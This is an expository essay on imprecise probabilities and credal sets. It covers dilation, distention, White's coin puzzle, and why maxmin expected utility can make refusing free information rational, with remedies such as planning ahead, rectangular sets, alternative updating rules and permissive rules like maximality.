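Wasserman and Seidenfeld show that anyone with an imprecise probability for any event, however narrow the range, faces dilation of some event once independent coin tosses are available. For example, the regulator's probability that the technology is dangerous ranges from 1% to 10%. Suppose she tosses a biased coin that lands heads 47% of the time, and doesn't look at the result. Let G be the event that the technology is dangerous, or the biased coin lands heads, or both. The probability of G is between 47.5% and 52.3%. She then tosses a fair coin. Let M be the event that the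 fair coin lands heads and G is true, or it lands tails and G is false. Before she sees the fair coin, the probability of M is exactly 50%. Afterwards it ranges from about 48% to 52%, whichever way the fair coin landed.

Statisticians often build a credal set by taking a best-guess distribution and allowing a small probability ε that some other distribution is correct. If the best guess is a continuous distribution over the real numbers, some events dilate however small ε is. Yet no event dilates under some much larger credal sets, such as the set of all distributions on an interval whose highest density is at most a fixed multiple of their lowest. Dilation therefore depends on the shape of the set as well as its size. Adding independent coin tosses brings dilation back even for this larger set.

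None of this shows how often dilation affects an event that anyone cares about. The regulator, for example, has no interest in the event built from her two coins. Wasserman and Seidenfeld knew of a few real cases, including one in an expert system (a program that reasons from stored knowledge) and one in predicting data from an exponential distribution. They had no measure of how common such cases were, and they advised statisticians neither to worry about the problem nor to dismiss it.

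### Dilation and distention

In dilation, the range for one event widens. A person may care more about her uncertainty as a whole, and Stewart and Nielsen, in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, define a different effect to capture this. They take the distance between two distributions P and Q to be the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event:

d(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

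The diameter of a credal set is the largest distance between any two of its members. (With infinitely many events or distributions, a least upper bound replaces the maximum.) An observation *distends* the set if the set's diameter is larger after every possible result than it was before.

Neither effect implies the other. In the urn case, the probability of black dilates without distention. The event "the urn is X and the marble is black, or the urn is Y and the marble is white" has probability 1 if all the black marbles are in X, and 0 if they are all in Y. The diameter is therefore already 1, the largest possible, before anyone learns which urn it is, and remains 1 afterwards.

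Stewart and Nielsen give an example of distention without dilation. Four possible states have probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6 under one distribution and 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 under another. The distance between the distributions is 0.1. Learning that the true state is one of the first two raises the distance to 1/6, and learning that the state is one of the last two raises it to 3/28, or about 0.107. But no observation on these four states dilates any event.

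David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two Bayesians who agree on which events are possible will almost certainly come to agree as shared evidence accumulates. Several papers present dilation as the opposite of this convergence. Stewart and Nielsen introduced distention partly to correct that contrast. Blackwell and Dubins measured agreement by the distance d, so the true opposite, at least in the short run, is distention. If the credal set represents a committee that cannot act without near-agreement, a devious experimenter could use distention to drive its members further apart whatever the result of the experiment. Stewart and Nielsen leave open whether distention can also give someone a reason to refuse free information.

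### White's coin puzzle

Some philosophers regard dilation as a reason to give up imprecise probabilities. Roger White argued for this in 2010 with a puzzle about coins. In the version that Pedersen and Wheeler discuss, there is one fair coin and one mystery coin, whose probability β of landing heads could be anything between 0 and 1. Someone tosses both coins independently and truthfully announces whether they match. Given that they match, how likely is it that the fair coin landed heads?

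Both coins land heads with probability β/2 and both land tails with probability (1 − β)/2, so they match with probability 1/2 whatever β is. Given a match, the probability that the fair coin landed heads is (β/2)/(1/2) = β. If the coins do not match, it is 1 − β. So the announcement dilates the probability of heads on the fair coin from 1/2 to everything between 0 and 1.

White found this absurd. It is hard to see how anyone could learn about a fair coin by hearing that it matches a coin they know nothing about, so the probability should remain at 1/2. But if it remains at 1/2 under every distribution, β must also be 1/2, which means the mystery coin's probability was never imprecise. White concluded that we should reject imprecise probabilities.

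The philosopher James Joyce replied in 2011 that an announcement can be "uninformative" in two senses. It can be independent of the toss, in which case the probability should not change, or it can interact with the toss in an unknown way. A match is strong evidence about the fair coin for anyone who knows β, so there are no grounds for treating it as independent. On this view, dilation is the correct response.

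Pedersen and Wheeler think each of them is partly right. With a single probability distribution, learning B leaves the probability of A unchanged exactly when A and B are independent. With a credal set, learning B may leave the *range* for A unchanged even though some distributions in the set make A and B dependent, and learning A may change the range for B even though learning B does not change the range for A. Pedersen and Wheeler accept Joyce's claim that the match and the fair toss are dependent, but they argue that a person may consistently hold that the match is irrelevant to her estimate of the fair toss. They call dilation "improper" when it comes from a credal set that leaves out something the person knows about how the events are related. They consider it entirely proper in the case of the two dependent tosses.

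They support this with a bet, which they credit to the philosopher Clark Glymour. Whenever the coins match, a player guesses which side they both show, and wins or loses 1 euro. If she guesses heads with probability q, her expected gain per match is

(2q − 1)(2β − 1)

If she keeps her probability at 1/2 and tosses another fair coin to make her guess, q is 1/2 and she breaks even whatever β is. With any other q, an opponent who knows her strategy and can choose β will bankrupt her in the long run.

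The bet is weaker support than it looks. A player who believes that the probability of heads is 1/2 expects to break even with every q, so her belief gives her no reason to toss the extra coin. A player whose probability has dilated does have a reason. If β could be anything from 0 to 1, tossing the coin is the only strategy that keeps her lowest expected gain from falling below 0, so maxmin expected utility requires it. Pedersen and Wheeler also grant that a player can break even in the same way with two dependent tosses, where they accept dilation, so the bet does not distinguish the two cases.

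A more direct reason to side with Joyce is that, once the player knows the coins match, "the fair coin landed heads" and "the mystery coin landed heads" are either both true or both false. If she keeps 1/2 for the first and a range from 0 to 1 for the second, she will value bets on them differently even though the bets are certain to pay the same. To avoid this without dilation, she would have to set the mystery coin's probability to 1/2 after hearing of a match. But a match is no evidence about the coin's bias, because the probability of a match is 1/2 whatever β is.

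### Whether dilation discredits imprecise probabilities

Joyce's reply does not remove the practical oddity that the bettor in the urn case accepts a bet now, although she knows she would reject it after any result. She violates a principle, stated by Wasserman and Seidenfeld, that a gamble should not be acceptable to someone beforehand if she would find it clearly unacceptable after every possible result. They disagreed about this principle. Wasserman thought violations unacceptable, and Seidenfeld did not join him in saying so. Their paper also distinguishes two uses of a credal set. If the set stands in for a single probability that nobody has yet worked out, more work will remove the dilation. If the set completely describes what someone believes, there is nothing more to work out and the violation is permanent.

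Constantinos Goutis, a statistician who commented on Wasserman and Seidenfeld's paper, offered what may be the best short defence. He argued that dilation reveals uncertainty that was already there. The bettor never knew how colour was related to urn. This ignorance did not affect her overall probability of black, because k cancels out, but it does affect her probability of black once she learns the urn. The diameter of her credal set is the same before and after she learns it, which supports Goutis's view.

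Stewart and Nielsen add that dilation looks much less strange if the credal set represents a committee. One member thinks that X holds most of the black marbles and another thinks that Y does, so both put the probability of black at 1/2. When they hear that the urn is X, one raises his estimate and the other lowers hers, as each should. Stewart and Nielsen also argue that requiring exact probabilities would not guarantee that free information is always welcome. In some problems with infinitely many possible results, someone with exact probabilities can know in advance that any result will raise her probability for a particular event, and she too may refuse free information. This is a fair point, but it applies only to infinite problems, whereas dilation can occur with just two urns and twenty marbles.

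Some who worry about dilation propose changing how people update or restricting which credal sets they may hold. Bradley and Steele examine both strategies in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, and elsewhere conclude that dilation is not a good reason to abandon prior-by-prior updating.

### When a wider range leads to a worse decision

The committee defence concerns what it is reasonable to believe. It does not show what the information is worth, because a range can widen without changing what anyone does. Suppose the regulator knows that the probability of danger is exactly p, and the technology has an indicator light that is green half the time and red half the time. She does not know how the colour is related to danger, if at all. Every dangerous system might show green, or every one might show red. Whichever colour she sees, her probability of danger then ranges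 from 0 to 2p.

| Probability of danger | Range after either colour | Lowest expected utility of approval after either colour | Choice without looking | Choice after looking | Value of looking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.04 | 0 to 0.08 | 1.2 | Approve | Approve | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 to 0.1 | -1 | Approve | Withhold | -4.5 |
| 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 | -12 | Withhold | Withhold | 0 |

The light dilates the probability of danger in all three rows, and by the largest amount in the last. Looking has a negative value only in the middle row, where it leads her to withhold approval that was worth 4.5. For a regulator who uses maxmin expected utility and chooses step by step, looking has a negative value whenever p is between 1/22 and 1/11 (about 4.5% and 9.1%). Below that range, approval is still the better choice after looking, even in the worst case. Above it, she would have withheld approval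 anyway. Kurt Weichselberger and Sigrid Pöhlmann, who came across dilation in the expert system, suggested not gathering information that causes it. That advice is too broad, since a regulator with p = 0.04 loses nothing by looking.

Noticing the dilation can also be useful because, as Pedersen and Wheeler point out, it alerts a person to a possible dependence, which she may then investigate. If the regulator with p = 0.05 found out that every dangerous system shows red, she could approve on green and withhold on red. Her expected utility would be 5, compared with 4.5 if she never looked.

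Information can also have negative value without dilation. The bettor at Ellsberg's urn would pay not to hear whether the ball was yellow, but her case does not involve dilation, because if she hears that it is yellow, the probability of each colour becomes exactly 0 or 1. Like the regulator at p = 0.05, she expects to switch after hearing the news to a choice that looks worse to her now. A plan made in advance would prevent the switch if they could keep to it, and a rule that left both options admissible would at least not force them to switch.

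## Planning ahead and other ways to update

The bettor with the two urns would pay to stay ignorant because she foresees that the information would lead her to decline a bet worth 1 that she would otherwise take. Decision theorists have proposed changing how she chooses, which distributions she starts with, or how she updates them. Most of these remedies raise the value of the information from -1 to 0, but each has another drawback.

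### Keeping to a plan

Before she learns which urn it is, the bettor can choose among four plans. The table gives their expected values for three ways of splitting the marbles, where k is again the number of black marbles in X.

| Plan | k = 0 | k = 5 | k = 10 | Lowest value over all splits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bet whichever urn it is | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bet only if it is X | -0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | -0.5 |
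| Bet only if it is Y | 1.5 | 0.5 | -0.5 | -0.5 |
| Decline whichever urn it is | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under maxmin expected utility, she plans to bet no matter which urn it is. The plan is worth 1, the same as without the information, so the information is worth 0.

The value can never be negative for someone who plans ahead. Let V be the worth that a decision rule assigns to an act or a plan, given its payoff in every state. For each act a, one of the available plans is to take a whatever the result. Free information changes no payoffs, so this plan pays the same as a in every state and has the same worth. The best plan is at least as good as any of these, which gives

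max over plans δ of V(δ) ≥ max over acts a of V(a)

Under maxmin expected utility, a fee of c lowers the value of every plan by c, so the most she would pay is the left side minus the right side, which is at least 0. The proof assumes only that she is certain she will keep to the plan. Unlike Good's theorem, it does not use Bayes' rule or a single probability.

In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye extends the argument to choices between two free tests. One test is more informative than another if adding noise to its results can reproduce the other's results. For example, someone with a weather forecast that is right 90% of the time can imitate one that is right 80% of the time by carrying an umbrella with probability 7/8 when her forecast predicts rain and 1/8 when it does not. She then has her umbrella on 80% of wet days and 20% of dry ones, as if she had followed the weaker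 forecast. She can do anything with the better forecast that she could do with the weaker one, so a planner never loses by taking the better one.

The proof assumes that a plan's worth depends only on its own payoffs, and regret can violate this because it compares a plan with the others on offer. Suppose the regulator's range for the probability of danger is 1% to 10%, she measures shortfalls in expected utility, and she does not randomise. Approving has a largest shortfall of 1 when she has no test, but her best plan with the test has a largest shortfall of 3.26. The test raises the standard of comparison without making her worse off, since by the new standard her best choice without the test has a largest shortfall of 3.4. The difficulty disappears if she measures regret state by state, because the best payoff in each state is the same with or without a test.

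If the bettor plans ahead and then hears that the urn is X, her plan requires her to take the bet even though its lowest expected value is then -1. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether taking it is rational. As Ye recounts, David Gauthier, Mark Machina and Edward McClennen hold that a rational person treats all her future decisions as one choice and sticks to the best plan. Patrick Maher and Teddy Seidenfeld hold that an earlier plan has no bearing on what she should do now. The dispute may depend on whether a person is one agent extended over time or a series of momentary selves with separate interests.

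Ye takes no side and claims only that information never hurts people who are certain they will keep to their plans. A commitment device can provide that certainty. For example, the bettor could sign for the bet before anyone names the urn. A regulator who keeps the power to withhold approval would find it harder to bind herself.

### Rectangular sets

The switch arises because the bettor's worst case changes with the news. If the urn is X, the worst split puts all the white marbles in X, and if it is Y, the worst split puts them all in Y. No single split is worst for both. Judged as a whole, the plan to bet either way is worth 1 under every split. But if she takes the worst split for each urn separately, the average is

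½ × (−1) + ½ × (−1) = −1

In 2003, the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider found a condition, which they called rectangularity, under which the two calculations always agree. A credal set is rectangular for an observation if we can take the probabilities of the results from one distribution in the set, combine them with the probabilities given each result from any others, and always get a distribution that is also in the set. The worst case for a whole plan then consists of the worst cases for each result. Grünwald and Halpern (2007) prove in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* that with such a set, some plan is best in advance and still best after every result. A bettor who updates prior by prior then has no reason to pay to avoid the observation.

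Her own set is not rectangular, because the number of black marbles in X fixes the number in Y. To make it rectangular, she has to let the two numbers vary independently, which turns the eleven possible splits into 121 combinations, including one with no black marbles in either urn. Before she learns anything, the probability of black then ranges from 0 to 1 and the bet's expected value from -1 to 3. She therefore declines the bet at the start, and the information is worth 0 because it can no longer make her give up a bet she would have taken. But this result requires her to treat having no black marbles in either urn as possible, when she knows that ten of the marbles are black.

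The same repair causes a bigger problem in Ellsberg's urn example, in the version where the bettor also wins on yellow. Mixing and matching forces her to treat the number of red balls as anything from 10 to 90, although she knows that it is 30. Naming black no longer guarantees her a 2/3 chance of winning, so she names red instead, which reverses the choice that Ellsberg wanted to explain. Similarly, the regulator who knew that the probability of danger was exactly 5% must treat it as anything from 0 to 10% if she might look at the indicator light.

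The table compares what each of them can expect in the worst case, in dollars for Ellsberg's urn and in utility for the others.

| Decision | Without information | With information, step by step | With information, planning ahead | Rectangular set, with or without information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two urns | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ellsberg's urn, yellow also wins | 66.67 | 33.33 | 66.67 | 33.33 |
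| Indicator light, 5% danger | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |

In all three decisions, enlarging the set leaves the decision-maker exactly as badly off before the news as choosing step by step would leave her after it.

Riedel, Tallon and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Dynamically Consistent Preferences Under Imprecise Probabilistic Information*, separate the probabilistic information a person receives from the set of distributions she adopts, and find that dynamic consistency implies rectangular sets. Dynamic consistency means, roughly, that if she would prefer one plan to another whatever she learned, she also prefers it beforehand. A set that makes her dynamically consistent for one observation may not do so for another, so a bettor who might be told either the urn or something else has to know which it will be before she settles her beliefs. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* notes that Epstein and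 Schneider had to restrict the events on which beliefs are updated to avoid reducing to ordinary expected utility.

Rectangularity suits some problems. If two strangers had filled the urns separately, with no fixed total, the larger set would be the right one and the bettor would have no reason to like the bet in the first place. But rectangularity is a poor fix for a bettor who knows the total.

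### The case for ignoring the news

Grünwald and Halpern explain the switch by imagining a bookie who wants the bettor to lose. If the bookie has to fill the urns before the coin toss, nothing he does can bring the bet's expected value below 1, so planning ahead is the right strategy, and she should bet and ignore the news. If he can fill them after seeing which urn the coin selected, he will put all the white marbles in that urn, so prior-by-prior updating is the right strategy, and she should decline.

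They accept that most people face no bookie, and regard the games as a way to see what each method protects against. That view seems to favour planning ahead in the two-urn problem. The marbles are placed before the toss and do not move when someone names the urn, so a bettor who declines is guarding against a trick that nobody can play.

They also give a condition under which ignoring an observation is the best plan. For every overall probability that the credal set allows for the event that matters, the set must contain a distribution that gives the event that probability and makes the observation independent of it. The two urns satisfy this condition, because black has probability 1/2 under every split and the urns are identical when k is 5. The regulator's indicator light also satisfies it. Her test does not, because its result is never independent of danger. When her range is 1% to 10%,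 ignoring the test would lose the 2.4 it is worth.

A doctor who must treat a patient for either flu or tuberculosis is in the bettor's position if she learns the patient's address but has no idea how addresses relate to disease. *When Ignorance is Bliss*, an earlier paper by the same two authors, uses this example and observes that many doctors would ignore the address. An obvious alternative is to put a uniform prior over the possible relations and learn from experience. The paper tests this in a problem with two equally likely outcomes, where one kind of wrong prediction carries a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 1.4. If the observation is irrelevant, then after four past cases the expected loss is about 14% higher with a uniform prior than when ignoring the observation (0.57 against 0.50). But if the observation reveals the outcome, ignoring it adds 0.5 to the expected loss per prediction.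 Ignoring the observation is therefore a cautious policy for someone with few cases to learn from, but it can lead to much larger losses if she keeps doing so as cases accumulate.

Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, add calibration, a standard that does not depend on payoffs. If forecasts are calibrated, it rains on about 10% of the days given a 10% chance of rain. The bettor who ignores the urn is calibrated because she gives black a probability of 1/2 every time, and over many tosses half the marbles are black, however the urns divide them. The bettor who updates prior by prior reports "between 0 and 1" every time, which is never wrong but gives no information.

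Using news can be better than ignoring it, even when its relation to the outcome is uncertain. In the Monty Hall problem, a player picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat and lets her switch. She does not know how he chooses when both other doors hide goats. Always switching gives her a 2/3 chance of winning under every distribution in her credal set, while ignoring the host gives her a 1/3 chance.

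Prior-by-prior updating gives her weaker guidance. The probability that her own door hides the car then ranges from 0 to 1/2. In the worst case, 1/2, switching is no better than tossing a coin between the two closed doors, so her rule lets her toss the coin, which would win only half the time. The 2007 paper presents this as a case where the best plan amounts to neither conditioning on the new information nor ignoring it. That is slightly too strong, because conditioning also permits switching. The 2014 version uses a variation of the puzzle instead.

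### Updating rules that protect the plan

The problem may come from updating every distribution, including those that the evidence counts against. Under maximum-likelihood updating, a person keeps only the distributions that gave the observed result its highest probability. This solves the problem for the bettor at Ellsberg's urn when yellow also wins. "Not yellow" was most probable if there were no yellow balls, so she concludes that 60 balls are black and names black, as planned. But it creates a problem in the version where yellow loses. There she would name red without the information, for a certain 1/3 chance of winning. After hearing "not yellow" she would name black, which could have had no chance of winning. If she chooses step by step, she would now pay up to $33.33 to avoid the news in that version, rather than in the one where yellow wins.

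Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, use likelihood less drastically. They describe a delivery robot that has dropped 1,000 cupcakes and broken either one or ten. A passer-by reports that the first 100 are intact. Prior-by-prior updating keeps both hypotheses but does not reflect that "ten broken" is now less plausible. Halpern and Leung give each distribution a weight and multiply it by the probability that the distribution assigned to the evidence. If both hypotheses start with equal weight, "ten broken" ends with a weight of about 0.39 for every 1 on "one broken". As evidence from a stable source accumulates, the weight concentrates on the distributions closest to the truth.

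Neither method helps with the two urns. The coin selects X with probability 1/2 under every split, so the news is not evidence for one split over another and cannot by itself justify removing distributions from the set. Every distribution stays in the set and keeps its weight, and under maxmin expected utility the value of the information stays at -1.

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, narrow the credal set for a different reason. They require that an act that was best before the news remain best afterwards among the acts that differ from it only in cases the news has not ruled out. The bettor therefore applies Bayes' rule to only part of her credal set, and her plan and the options she had determine which part. If she hears X, she keeps only the splits that give X at least three black marbles, because with fewer the bet would have a negative expected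 value. She does the same for Y if she hears Y. Either way she goes ahead with the bet, so the information is worth 0.

Hanany and Klibanoff's example uses an urn of 120 balls. With the colours changed to match Ellsberg's, 40 are red, the decision-maker thinks that between 30 and 50 are black, and the rest are yellow. Once she learns that the ball drawn is not yellow, prior-by-prior updating puts the probability of red between 4/9 and 4/7, and she names red whether or not yellow would have won. Under their rules, if yellow would also have won, she keeps only the distributions with at least 40 black balls, so that she can name black as planned. If yellow would have lost, she keeps those with at most 40 and names red.

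Exactly 40 black balls would support both plans, but Hanany and Klibanoff rule this out by adding a third option that pays 19/36 of the prize whether the ball is red or black. Supporting both plans would then require the probability of red to be at least 19/36 in one version and at most 17/36 in the other.

The approach is practical. Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011), in *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs*, provide algorithms for it, and *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* proposes dynamically consistent rules for other models, including minimax regret with a credal set. But it gives up the idea that beliefs should depend only on evidence. Suppose a second bettor faces the mirror image of the two-urn bet, winning 3 on white and losing 1 on black. When both bettors hear X, the first rules out fewer than three black marbles in X and the second rules out more than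 seven. They started with the same credal set and have the same evidence, but they now disagree because they placed different bets. The trimmed set may be better understood as a device for sticking to a plan than as a description of what the bettor believes.

Lin (2024), in *Updating under Imprecise Information*, derives an updating rule from a condition on sources of information. The condition is that a person should choose an uncertain option over a certain one if it is the better choice under every source the signal might have come from. In the two-urn case, each possible split acts as a different source. When she hears X, betting is better under the splits that put three or more black marbles in X, and declining is better under the others, so this condition alone does not require her to bet.

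*Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2018) proposes proxy updating, which is designed to exclude cases where all news is bad news. Under any rule that excludes them, the bet must be worth at least 1 after at least one of the two results. If the rule also treats the two urns alike, the bet must be worth at least 1 after either result, so the bettor keeps it and the information is worth 0. Unlike Hanany and Klibanoff's rules, proxy updating depends only on payoffs that are still possible, but people who use it may care *when* they learn something, even if nothing they can do depends on it.

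### Aversion to information as an objection

Peter Wakker identified a conflict in 1988 that affects all these rules and remedies. In Ye's account of his argument, a person strictly prefers "a if E happens, otherwise c" to "b if E happens, otherwise c", but would strictly prefer b to a once she knew that E had happened. If she learns whether E happened before she chooses, she will end up with "b if E happens, otherwise c", which she likes less, so she will refuse to find out. In Ellsberg's urn example, E is "not yellow", a is naming black, b is naming red, and c is winning on yellow.

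Someone who follows what economists call consequentialism looks only at what is still possible, so after hearing "not yellow" they must choose the same colour whether or not yellow would have won. But people who make Ellsberg's choices want red when yellow loses and black when yellow wins. Unless the news leaves them exactly indifferent between red and black, they will depart from their plan in one of the two cases. Hanany and Klibanoff point out that no model that works backwards from the final choice can produce both of Ellsberg's preferences when this news comes before the choice.

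So Ellsberg's choices, consequentialism and dynamic consistency cannot all be kept. Planning ahead gives up consequentialism, as do Hanany and Klibanoff's rules. Rectangular sets can give up Ellsberg's choices, and step-by-step choice with prior-by-prior updating gives up dynamic consistency. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* tested experimentally which of the three people give up. It rejected Bayesian updating for more than half of the subjects, and sorted those who did not fit standard theory into people who keep to their plans, people who foresee that they will depart from them, and people who depart from them without foreseeing it.

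Wakker took the conflict as a reason to keep to expected utility. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued more broadly in 2009 that theories of ambiguity aversion have implications for choice over time, including the refusal of free information, that are unreasonable enough to cast doubt on the theories. Seidenfeld, who does not oppose credal sets, also counts it against the worst-case rule that someone following it may pay to stay ignorant. *When Ignorance is Bliss* reports his view and agrees with him about applying the rule afresh after each result, but defends applying it to whole plans.

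Marciano Siniscalchi replied to Al-Najjar and Weinstein in the same year, in a paper called *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*. He argued that the refusal reflects a trade-off between information and commitment. Information itself never has a negative value, even under ambiguity, but accepting it can mean losing the ability to commit to a plan. In symbols, let V₀ be what the bettor can expect without the information, and let V-plan and V-step be what she can expect with it if she plans ahead or chooses step by step. Then

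V-step − V₀ = (V-plan − V₀) − (V-plan − V-step)

The first bracket is the value of the information to someone who can commit, and the second is the value lost by being unable to commit. Neither can be negative. For the two urns, the first is 0 and the second is 1.

Both brackets matter if the news is a mixture. Suppose a messenger will tell the bettor the marble's colour with probability q, and otherwise only which urn it came from. If she can commit to a plan, she bets unless she hears "white", which is worth 1.5q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 0.5q. If she can't, she bets only when she hears "black", which is worth 1.5q. The news adds 0.5q to the value of her best plan, but she loses 1 − q because she can't commit to that plan. She listens if q is above 2/3 and pays to avoid the messenger if it is below.

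This makes her refusal understandable and shows that she isn't afraid of knowledge as such, but it doesn't fully answer the critics. Odysseus needed the mast because the sirens would change what he wanted. The news doesn't change what the bettor wants or where the marbles are, and it gives her no evidence for one split over another. She needs protection only from her own decision rule, and a critic can fairly say that she should change the rule rather than pay people not to tell her the news.

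## When refusing free information is allowed but not required

The bettor with the two urns pays to stay ignorant because maxmin expected utility requires her to decline a bet if any distribution in her credal set gives it a lower expected utility than declining. Other rules permit either choice when the distributions disagree about which is better. Under these rules, she is sometimes allowed to refuse free information but never required to.

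### A bonus for waiting

Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld gave a case in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008) where the decision-maker turns down information even though it comes with a reward. In their first problem, with rain as the uncertain event, the probability of rain, p, could be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. There is a bet on rain and a bet against it. Suppose each gains 0.6 if it wins and loses 0.4 otherwise. The bet on rain has an expected value of p − 0.4, and the bet against it 0.6 − p. Both range from −0.15 to 0.35.

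A fair coin, which has nothing to do with the weather, selects one of the bets. The decision-maker can agree now to take whichever bet the coin selects, which is worth

½ × (p − 0.4) + ½ × (0.6 − p) = 0.1

for every p. Or she can wait, see how the coin lands, and then take or decline the bet it has selected. If she waits, she gets a bonus of 0.05 whatever she does next.

Under maxmin expected utility, she declines either bet once she has seen the coin, because the bet's lowest expected value is then -0.15. She foresees this, so waiting is worth only the bonus of 0.05, while not waiting is worth 0.10. Her rule therefore requires her to refuse both the information and the bonus. With no bonus, she would pay up to 0.10 not to see the coin.

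### Maximality and E-admissibility

The two main permissive rules differ only in the order of their conditions, which is easiest to see in symbols. EU(a, p) is the expected utility of option a under distribution p.

- Maximality, which Walley defended, admits option a if for every other option b there is some p in the credal set with EU(a, p) ≥ EU(b, p).
- E-admissibility, which is Levi's rule, admits option a if there is some p in the credal set with EU(a, p) ≥ EU(b, p) for every other option b.

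An option is maximal if, for each rival, some distribution in the credal set gives the option at least as much expected utility as that rival. The distribution can differ from rival to rival. E-admissibility requires a single distribution that works against all rivals, so every E-admissible option is also maximal. With only two options, the rules permit the same choices, at least if the credal set is closed and convex.

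With three options, maximality and E-admissibility can differ. Suppose the decision-maker may bet on rain, bet against it or do neither. Doing neither is maximal, since the bet on rain is worse than nothing if p is 0.25 and the bet against it is worse than nothing if p is 0.75. But it is not E-admissible, because for every p at least one of the bets is worth 0.1 or more. Bradley and Steele remark that the two rules coincide in ordinary cases, where the sets of probabilities and utilities are closed and convex, but this example shows that the options matter too. If she can also toss a fair coin to choose her bet, the rules agree again. Both then exclude doing neither, because tossing the coin is worth 0.1 under every distribution.

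Once she has seen the coin in the waiting problem, she can take the selected bet or decline it, and both rules allow either choice. So when she decides whether to wait, she cannot predict what she will do afterwards. The table gives the expected value of each thing she might do, including the bonus.

| What she does | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waits, then takes either bet | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
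| Waits, then takes only a bet on rain | -0.025 | 0.10 | 0.225 |
| Waits, then takes only a bet against rain | 0.225 | 0.10 | -0.025 |
| Waits, then declines either bet | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Does not wait | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Neither rule, as usually stated, covers an option whose expected utility under a single distribution could be any of several numbers. Bradley and Steele extend both rules by giving each option the full set of these numbers. Under a given distribution, one option then beats another only if its lowest number is above the other's highest. At p = 0.75, for example, waiting could be worth anything from -0.025 to 0.225 and not waiting is worth 0.10, so neither option beats the other. Neither beats the other at any other p either, so both rules allow her to wait or not.

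### Bradley and Steele's trilemma

Bradley and Steele present the problem as three claims that are each attractive but cannot all be true.

1. Paying to avoid free evidence is irrational.
2. It can be rational to have imprecise beliefs.
3. Every plausible decision rule for imprecise beliefs sometimes sanctions paying to avoid free evidence.

They regard giving up the second claim as a last resort. They also consider defining evidence as free only if the decision-maker's own rule would not have her pay to avoid it. That would make the first claim trivially true, and they reject it because Good's definition already makes sense for a wide range of decision theories. They instead weaken the first claim to say that avoiding free evidence, whether or not she pays to do so, should never be the *only* admissible choice when learning is also available. Maxmin expected utility fails this standard,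 while maximality meets it.

They picture a credal set as a committee, which at first seems to offer an easier solution. Each member has a single probability, so Good's theorem applies to each. In the waiting problem, the member with p = 0.75 would wait and then take only a bet on rain, for an expected 0.225. The member with p = 0.25 would take only a bet against rain and expects the same. The member with p = 0.5 would take either bet and expects 0.15. All of them expect more than the 0.10 they would get by not waiting, so it seems the committee should agree to wait.

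Each member is wrong to imagine that she will control the later choice, because the committee will make it. If the committee uses maxmin expected utility, it will decline whichever bet the coin selects. Every member can see that waiting is then worth 0.05, so they will vote unanimously not to wait. Bradley and Steele think that Seidenfeld overlooks this in some of his remarks in a 2004 paper. The point matters because, if each member could value learning as though she were in charge, the committee would never pay to avoid free evidence and there would be no trilemma.

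### Why learning is always admissible

The theorem behind their solution is that, under maximality, learning free evidence is always an admissible choice. It assumes step-by-step choice and prior-by-prior updating. The proof applies Good's theorem to each prior separately.

Take any member i of the committee, and let a(i, k) be the act that she thinks best after result k. No other act can beat a(i, k) under every distribution, because none beats it under hers. So a(i, k) is admissible for the committee after result k, and the committee might choose it. The committee might even choose i's favourite after every result. The set of values that i gives to learning therefore includes

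Σₖ Pᵢ(Eₖ) × EUᵢ(a(i, k) given Eₖ)

which is what she would expect if she were in charge. By Good's theorem, this is at least as high as the value of the best act she could choose without learning. The highest number she gives to learning is thus never below the lowest number she gives to not learning, and not learning cannot beat learning under her distribution. As this is true of every member, maximality never excludes learning. The same argument works for E-admissibility, since an act that some member thinks best is E-admissible by definition.

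The theorem does not rule out paying. Bradley and Steele think no plausible rule can do better, and their argument depends on two axioms of expected utility theory. Under the ordering axiom, a person can rank all her options. Under the independence axiom, if she prefers a to b, she also prefers a gamble between a and a third option c to the same gamble with b in place of a.

Maxmin expected utility keeps ordering but violates independence. In the waiting problem without the bonus, let a be getting nothing, b the bet on rain and c the bet against rain. The decision-maker prefers a to b, because a is worth 0 and b could be worth as little as -0.15. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether she gets c or one of the other two options. The gamble between b and c is worth 0.1, while the gamble between a and c could be worth as little as -0.075, so her preference reverses. As Wakker argued, this kind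 of reversal makes a step-by-step chooser refuse free information. Maximality gives up ordering instead, so she may have no preference between two options, in which case she is not required to pay.

### Whether permission is enough

A fair test of the solution is how much the permissive rules let someone pay to avoid free information. In the waiting problem without the bonus, a decision-maker who follows maximality may pay up to 0.175 not to see the coin, compared with at most 0.10 under maxmin expected utility. If she pays 0.17, her expected payoff is 0.1 − 0.17 = -0.07 under every distribution in her credal set, although she could have watched the coin for free, declined the bet and received 0. The rule allows this because, if p is 0.75, she might later take only a bet against rain, which would be worth -0.075. Likewise, in Bradley and Steele's own analysis of the two-urn bet, any fee below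 1.5 is admissible, though the bet it protects is worth only 1.

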